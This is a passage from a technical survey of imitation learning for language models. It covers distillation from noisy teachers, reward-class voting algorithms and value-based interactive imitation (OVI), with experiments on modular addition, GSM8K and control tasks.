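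All these results assume the same noise rate in every state, including states that only the learner reaches. This assumption may not hold for language-model teachers. Di and colleagues cite experiments in which a teacher's guidance became less effective as the student-written part of the answer grew longer.

### Modular addition and GSM8K

The experiments replace NAIL's weights, which a neural network cannot maintain, with gradient descent on the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities. The student generates each training answer by taking its most likely token at every step, while standard on-policy distillation samples the tokens. Sriraman and colleagues tried forward and reverse KL with both ways of generating answers. The baseline was ordinary log-loss cloning, without the correction for known noise.

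In the first task, one-layer transformers added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out each running sum. The clean teacher was almost always right. The noisy version had a 0.2 probability of replacing each running sum with a random digit, and after the first wrong sum it produced only random digits. All 31 sums in a recording are correct with probability $(0.8+0.2/7)^{31}\approx0.003$, so only about 8,800 of the 3 million recordings were fully correct. The clean teacher had needed roughly 160,000 examples to reach perfect accuracy.

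The second task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters taught one with 270 million, using 400,000 training problems. At temperature 1, the "clean" setting, the teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems. At temperature 4, the "noisy" setting, it often produced random characters and solved none. The student initially solved 9.09% of them.

| Training method | Addition, clean | Addition, noisy | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, noisy |
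| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | Solved, fastest | Failed | Well below the rest | 0% |
| Standard distillation, forward KL | Near chance | Failed | About 40% | 0% |
| Standard distillation, reverse KL | Learned more slowly | Failed | Slightly lower | 0% |
| NAIL-style, forward KL | Solved | Solved | About 40% | Above 9.09% |
| NAIL-style, reverse KL | Solved, slowly | Solved | Slightly lower | Above 9.09% |

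Standard distillation also failed under heavy noise, so interaction alone was not enough. The student's own sampling errors lead it to states where the teacher's answers are useless. In further runs on the addition task, all mixtures of forward and reverse KL reached perfect accuracy when the student used greedy decoding, but sampling from the student at a high temperature did substantial harm. The student's decoding method therefore mattered more here than the direction of the KL divergence.

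The addition task was designed to be hard for cloning, because a single error makes the rest of a recording useless. But its clean condition favours cloning over the interactive methods, because the recordings contain no errors while the teacher still gives random answers once the student has made a mistake. At some shorter lengths and lower noise rates, a little noise sped up cloning, perhaps because it exposed the learner to unusual states, as deliberate noise does in robotics.

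### Why fine-tuning was enough elsewhere

In the 2026 post-training experiments of Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning on a teacher's answers matched the teacher whenever the student could represent it, and on-policy distillation added nothing. These experiments compared the student with its teacher, so they measured the imitation gap. Sriraman and colleagues instead measure the distance to the clean policy, the better policy behind a noisy teacher. A clone can match the noisy teacher and still fall far short of the clean policy. Their theory also assumes that the student can represent its target, in this case the clean policy.

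The results themselves do not conflict. On clean modular addition, where teacher and student have the same design, cloning worked and was the fastest way to learn. It was also sufficient in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Cloning fell behind on clean GSM8K, but the student there was much smaller than the teacher, so misspecification can explain the difference. Only the noisy conditions, which Zhang and colleagues did not have, add something new.

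Sriraman and colleagues motivate their model with reports that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning even when the teacher is a reinforcement-trained model of the student's own architecture, but Zhang and colleagues tested three such teachers and found no advantage. If noise accounts for the reports, the teachers in them must be noisy enough to matter over a full answer, and a student trained on-policy should outperform its teacher. Neither paper measured the noise in an ordinary trained teacher.

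### Mistakes that more answers cannot correct

A teacher that fails at a whole task may still be useful step by step. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared two kinds of teacher for each of two small language models. One kind was trained by the same recipe as the student, and the other had received further reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation from the further-trained teacher worked even on problems that teacher could not solve, but the same-recipe teacher did not help even on problems it always solved. The accuracy of a teacher's final answers is thus a poor guide to the value of its token probabilities. However, the teacher's failures in this study came from hard problems, not random noise.

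Voting and repeated questions both fail if the teacher consistently prefers the wrong action. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, study this bias when correct rewards are available for one set of prompts but not for the target prompts. They compare the learner with the best student in its class, the one with the highest reward minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. They construct a case in which the teacher outperforms every student in the class, but a learner trained to match the teacher remains a fixed distance from the best student, even with unlimited data and whatever weight the learner gives to staying near the pretrained model.

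Their remedy corrects a copy of the teacher before the student learns from it:

1. The teacher answers a source prompt, and at a random position the student proposes an alternative to the teacher's token.
2. The pretrained model chooses between the two tokens and completes the answer, which then receives its true reward $r$ between 0 and 1.
3. The learner keeps the comparison with probability $e^{(r-1)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. At $\lambda=0.5$, it keeps every fully correct answer and 13.5% of those that earn nothing.
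4. The kept comparisons adjust the copy's preference between the two tokens, and the student takes a training step towards the corrected copy on the target prompts.

Hu and colleagues prove that the student converges to the best policy in its class if a single set of weights on known features describes the ideal policy for both source and target prompts. If this is only approximately true, some error remains, and its size depends on how badly the correction transfers.

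## When the goal is simpler than the demonstrator, 2025 to 2026

A learner still copies a policy after the demonstrator's mistakes are corrected, and much of that policy may have no effect on reward. Suppose a learner is trained to answer 1,000 questions, each with three correct answers that differ only in wording. The demonstrator chooses among the three by an arbitrary rule, such as one based on the number of letters in the question. The learner has to learn this rule to predict the demonstrator's answers, but it can score as well as the demonstrator by giving any correct answer.

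Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove that a learner can trivially match the demonstrator's value even when it cannot match the demonstrator's behaviour. In their example, each question has two possible answers and both are correct, so every learner gets a perfect score. The questions are drawn uniformly from a pool twice as large as the number of recorded demonstrations. At least half the questions are therefore missing from the recordings, and on those a learner can only guess which answer the demonstrator would give. As a result, for any learning method there is a demonstrator for which the average total variation distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's answer distributions is at least 1/4.

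### A small class of rewards

Joshi and colleagues treat a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ as one action, so $H=1$, and the learner never sees a reward. They assume that the true reward $r^\star(x,y)$, which lies between 0 and 1, belongs to a known small class $\mathcal R$, but they allow any demonstrator. The log-loss guarantee instead required the demonstrator's policy to belong to a small class $\Pi$ and allowed any reward.

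If the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. A learner can turn any policy class into a reward class that is no larger by replacing each policy with a reward that gives 1 to every answer the policy might produce and 0 to all others. A policy that does well under the reward built from the demonstrator's policy rarely gives an answer the demonstrator would never give, so it is also close to optimal under the true reward.

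The reverse conversion fails because a small reward class can allow a very large policy class. With 1,000 questions and three correct answers to each, a single reward is compatible with $7^{1000}$ policies that, for each question, choose evenly among some or all of the correct answers. The logarithm of the number of policies is about 1,946, while $\log|\mathcal R|$ is zero.

### Two failures of maximum likelihood

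Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rewards, one under which only 0 is correct and one under which both answers are. The first is the true reward, so the demonstrator always answers 0. A natural policy class for the learner contains every policy that always answers correctly under at least one of the two rewards. Log-loss training reproduces the recorded zeros, but the loss does not depend on how a policy answers questions missing from the data. A policy that answers 0 to the recorded questions and 1 to all the others therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it belongs to the class because both answers are correct under the second reward. With 1,000 recordings and 100,000 equally likely questions, this policy is right at most 1% of the time.

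Maximum likelihood can also fail when the class is shrunk to a single policy per reward, which picks evenly among the answers that reward accepts. Suppose there is one question. The first reward accepts 100 answers, the second accepts 101, and the two sets share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The second reward is the true one. Each recording has probability 1/100 under the first policy and 1/101 under the second, so maximum likelihood selects the first, which is right 1% of the time. More recordings only make that choice more certain, because the class is misspecified.

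The examples rule out a general guarantee for maximum likelihood that depends only on the size of the reward class, but neither is a realistic picture of fine-tuning. A network trained only on zeros would probably output 0 everywhere, and a clone allowed to repeat the one recorded answer would always be right.

### Voting with weights

In both examples, one answer is correct under every candidate reward that fits the recordings, so a learner can safely give it. When no such answer exists, the learner could give the one that most of the remaining candidates accept. The next demonstration then rules out at least one candidate, so the learner makes at most $|\mathcal R|-1$ mistakes. On some classes this majority rule makes about half that many mistakes, so a million candidates could lead to half a million.

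Joshi and colleagues change the voting weights. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a demonstrator that is always correct, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every candidate reward a weight of 1.
2. For each new question, give the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight. A candidate supports an answer if it counts the answer as correct.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer and set the weight of every candidate that rejects it to zero.
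4. Among the remaining candidates, double the weight of those that reject the learner's own answer.

The learner doubles these weights without knowing whether its answer was wrong. The total weight still never grows. Let $A$ be the weight of the candidates that accept the demonstrator's answer and reject the learner's, and $B$ the weight of those that do the opposite. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so $A\le B$. Doubling adds $A$, and step 3 removes at least $B$. The total therefore stays at or below its starting value of $|\mathcal R|$. The true reward never loses its weight, and that weight doubles with every mistake, so after $M$ mistakes

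$$2^M\le|\mathcal R|,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad M\le\log_2|\mathcal R|.$$

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes over any sequence of questions, however long. If it may give $k$ answers per question and only one needs to be right, a variant reduces the limit to $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal R|$, which is 6 when $k=9$.

To get a policy for new questions, the learner goes through $m$ recordings once and keeps the policy it had at each point. For every new question it picks one of these $m$ policies at random. If all the demonstrations are optimal, a version with gentler weight changes has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an optimality gap of at most

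$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal R|+12\log(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

For a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.027. Neither the number of possible answers nor the number of correct ones appears in it.

A suboptimal demonstrator's answer cannot rule out a candidate. The algorithm then lowers or raises each weight according to how far the demonstrator's and the learner's answers fall short of the best answer under that candidate. If the demonstrator is at most $\Delta$ short of the optimum, the imitation gap is at most of order

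$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\log|\mathcal R|}{m}}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{m}.$$

With the theorem's constants, $\Delta=0.1$ raises the bound in the same example from 0.027 to 0.20. Syed and Schapire published a similar weighting method in 2007 for tasks with known dynamics. Joshi and colleagues believe the analysis of that method carries over to this setting, but only at the slower rate of $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|/m}$.

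Unlike cloning, the method needs a list of candidate rewards and a way to find the answer with the most support. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the conference version of *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that a direct implementation takes time and memory proportional to $|\mathcal R|$. A reward network with a million weights has too many candidates to list, and the bound is no more informative than the log-loss bound for a policy network of that size. The method's advantage depends on correctness being simpler to describe than the demonstrator's style, which is plausible for arithmetic but much less clear for essays. Pretraining also gives developers a policy to start from, but how to derive a good reward class from it is an open question.

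### Tasks with several decisions

The same idea fails for longer tasks if the learner doesn't know where its actions lead. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the learner knows the reward exactly, so $|\mathcal R|=1$, and may question an optimal demonstrator on its own runs. It still needs of order $|S|/\varepsilon$ rounds to bring the imitation gap down to $\varepsilon$. Knowing that the destination is worth a point does not tell a driver which road goes there. (The result does not apply to language models, where each action simply adds a known token.)

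They therefore assume that the learner knows a class $\mathcal Q$ containing the demonstrator's value function $Q^{\pi_E}$, which gives the expected reward from taking each action and then following the demonstrator's policy. This function already accounts for the relevant dynamics, and it can be much simpler than the policy.

In one example, the learner sees a string of $n$ bits and chooses among three actions. Two are safe and lead to equally good states, and the third forfeits all reward. The demonstrator chooses between the safe actions using an arbitrary function of the string that picks each action for half the strings. For any policy class that contains every such demonstrator, the base-2 logarithm of the class's size is at least $2^n-n-1$, which is 1,013 for ten bits. Yet all these demonstrators have the same value function, which is ½ for each safe action and 0 for the third, whatever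 the string.

The ½ arises because the demonstrator makes a poor choice at the second step, so the saving doesn't require an optimal demonstrator. However, always taking the first action is optimal in every version of this task. The demonstrator in this example is hard to describe, even though the task is easy.

### Learning from values and questions

The method, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation), starts from the performance difference lemma averaged over the learner's states. The lemma contains the unknown function $Q^{\pi_E}$. Since $\mathcal Q$ includes it, replacing it with the worst member of the class gives an upper bound on the imitation gap:

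$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\hat\pi}}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_{E,h}(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)\big)Q_h(s,a)\Big].$$

The learner looks for a policy that makes this bound small, so that no value function in the class rates the demonstrator's actions much above its own. Swamy and colleagues had suggested this kind of objective in 2021. OVI works through the steps of the task in order, as forward training does. At step $h$:

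1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, record the states they reach at step $h$, and ask the demonstrator for an action in each.
2. Start with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability.
3. Find the function $Q$ in the class that most favours the demonstrator's answers over the current policy's actions.
4. Multiply the policy's probability for each action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale.
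5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and use the average of all the policies at step $h$.

Fixing the earlier policies first means that the distribution of states at step $h$ does not move while the learner is working on it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, OVI brings the imitation gap down to $\varepsilon$ after a number of answers of order

$$\frac{H^5R^4\log|A|\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

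up to further logarithms. The size of the policy class does not appear, but the other factors are very large. For 100 steps, one point per run, a target of 0.1 and all logarithms and constants set to 1, the bound is $10^{14}$ answers. A variant reduces this to order $H^3R^2\log|\mathcal Q|/\varepsilon^2$, or $10^8$ here, but still needs about as many runs as before.

Cloning a deterministic demonstrator takes on the order of $R\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon$ runs, or $1{,}000\log|\Pi|$ recorded actions in this case. By these bounds, the OVI variant needs fewer actions from the demonstrator only if $\log|\Pi|$ exceeds 100,000. Viano and colleagues leave open whether the strong dependence on the horizon is necessary.

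### Why recordings are not enough

A route-finding task shows why the learner has to ask questions. A drive starts at one of 1,000 equally likely addresses, and the driver can leave each one to the left or the right. One side, which varies by address, leads to a main road from which every route reaches the destination. The other leads to a back road with a fork, where only one turn reaches the destination. The demonstrator knows the correct turn, so either side has a value of 1 for it, but it always takes the main road. Two value functions are therefore enough to cover every version of the task. Both assign 1 to each side of every address, and they differ only at the fork.

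With 1,000 recordings, there is a 37% chance that any given address is missing. At a missing address the learner has to guess a side, reaches the fork half the time, and guesses wrongly there half the time. It loses a quarter of a point on average at these addresses, so the imitation gap is 0.092. Reducing the gap requires recordings from more addresses. An interactive learner only has to reach the fork once and ask which way to turn. After that, it can leave every address on either side.

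Viano and colleagues prove that even with two decisions, two candidate value functions and an optimal demonstrator, every method that learns from recordings alone needs of order $|S|/\varepsilon$ runs on some task. The number of runs still depends on the policy's complexity because, away from the recorded states, a learner can avoid places where it doesn't know what to do only by following the demonstrator's arbitrary habits.

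An offline learner that chooses actions only by their estimated values can do even worse. In the route-finding task, it splits evenly between left and right at every address, including those in the recordings, because both sides have the same value. It loses a quarter of a point even with unlimited data, while an ordinary clone loses nothing. Viano and colleagues prove a loss of at least 1/4 for a broad group of such methods, including SPOIL, from 2025. On their worst-case task, SPOIL's loss, averaged over 500 repetitions, stayed constant as the data increased, while OVI's fell to zero.

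SPOIL works if two conditions are added. The demonstrator must be optimal, and its recordings must cover the states that the learner's possible policies visit. No action has a higher value than an optimal demonstrator's, so the learner's expected loss, measured by $Q^{\pi_E}$, is non-negative in every state. The average loss over the learner's states is then at most the coverage coefficient times the average over the recorded states. The number of recordings proven to be enough grows with the fourth power of that coefficient, so a coefficient of 10 multiplies it by 10,000. On the route-finding task the coefficient is infinite, because the demonstrator never visits the fork. Viano and colleagues do not consider coverage an easy condition to meet in practice. Skilled demonstrators make it harder to meet because they avoid awkward states.

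Instead of either condition, SPOIL's original guarantee requires the class to contain the value function of every policy the algorithm might produce, though not necessarily the demonstrator's. A version of OVI that trains on both the learner's and the demonstrator's states works if either this requirement or OVI's own holds, and using it does not require knowing which.

An optimal demonstrator also makes OVI's class of value functions easier to build. From a policy class, the learner can construct value functions that give the maximum value to every action a policy might take and zero to the rest. If the demonstrator is suboptimal, a learner that relies on these functions can do worse than the demonstrator. For example, suppose the demonstrator chooses the good action over the bad one 90% of the time. The constructed function gives both actions the same value, so the learner takes each half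 the time. Over 100 steps, the learner earns 50 points and the demonstrator earns 90.

### Small learner networks

Viano and colleagues tested whether a small network can match a larger demonstrator more easily through values. They used four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The demonstrators were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Offline methods received ten demonstrations, and interactive methods had ten rounds of questions. They ran each experiment with 50 random seeds.

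With 64 units, cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks. As the networks shrank, both deteriorated, and OVI had the best average score. The reason varied by task. On the pole and the two-link arm, the value-based methods, OVI and SPOIL, clearly beat cloning and DAgger. On the pendulum and the spacecraft, the interactive methods, OVI and DAgger, did best, so querying the expert seems to have mattered more there than learning values.

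The results fit the theory but don't directly test its assumption, because nobody checked whether the small networks could represent the value function. The tested algorithm also differed from the one in the theorem. It used one policy network for all steps, trained on a mixture of the demonstrator's and the learner's states, and trained a separate value network, which cloning does not need.

### Choosing an answer token by token

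For language models, the hardest computation in the reward-class method is finding the best-supported answer among all possible ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers. OVI avoids this search by choosing one token at a time, using an estimated value for each possible next token.

In return, OVI needs a teacher that responds to the student's partial answers, and a model that can represent the value of each partial answer. The first requirement is realistic when developers control the teacher, and on-policy distillation already has it. A robot's human demonstrator would face the same burden as with DAgger. For the second, developers already train process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. But OVI needs the teacher's chance of finishing a partial answer correctly, which depends on the teacher's weaknesses as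 well as on what counts as correct. If the teacher performs badly after unusual openings, its value function may also be hard to represent. Viano and colleagues have not tried OVI on language models.
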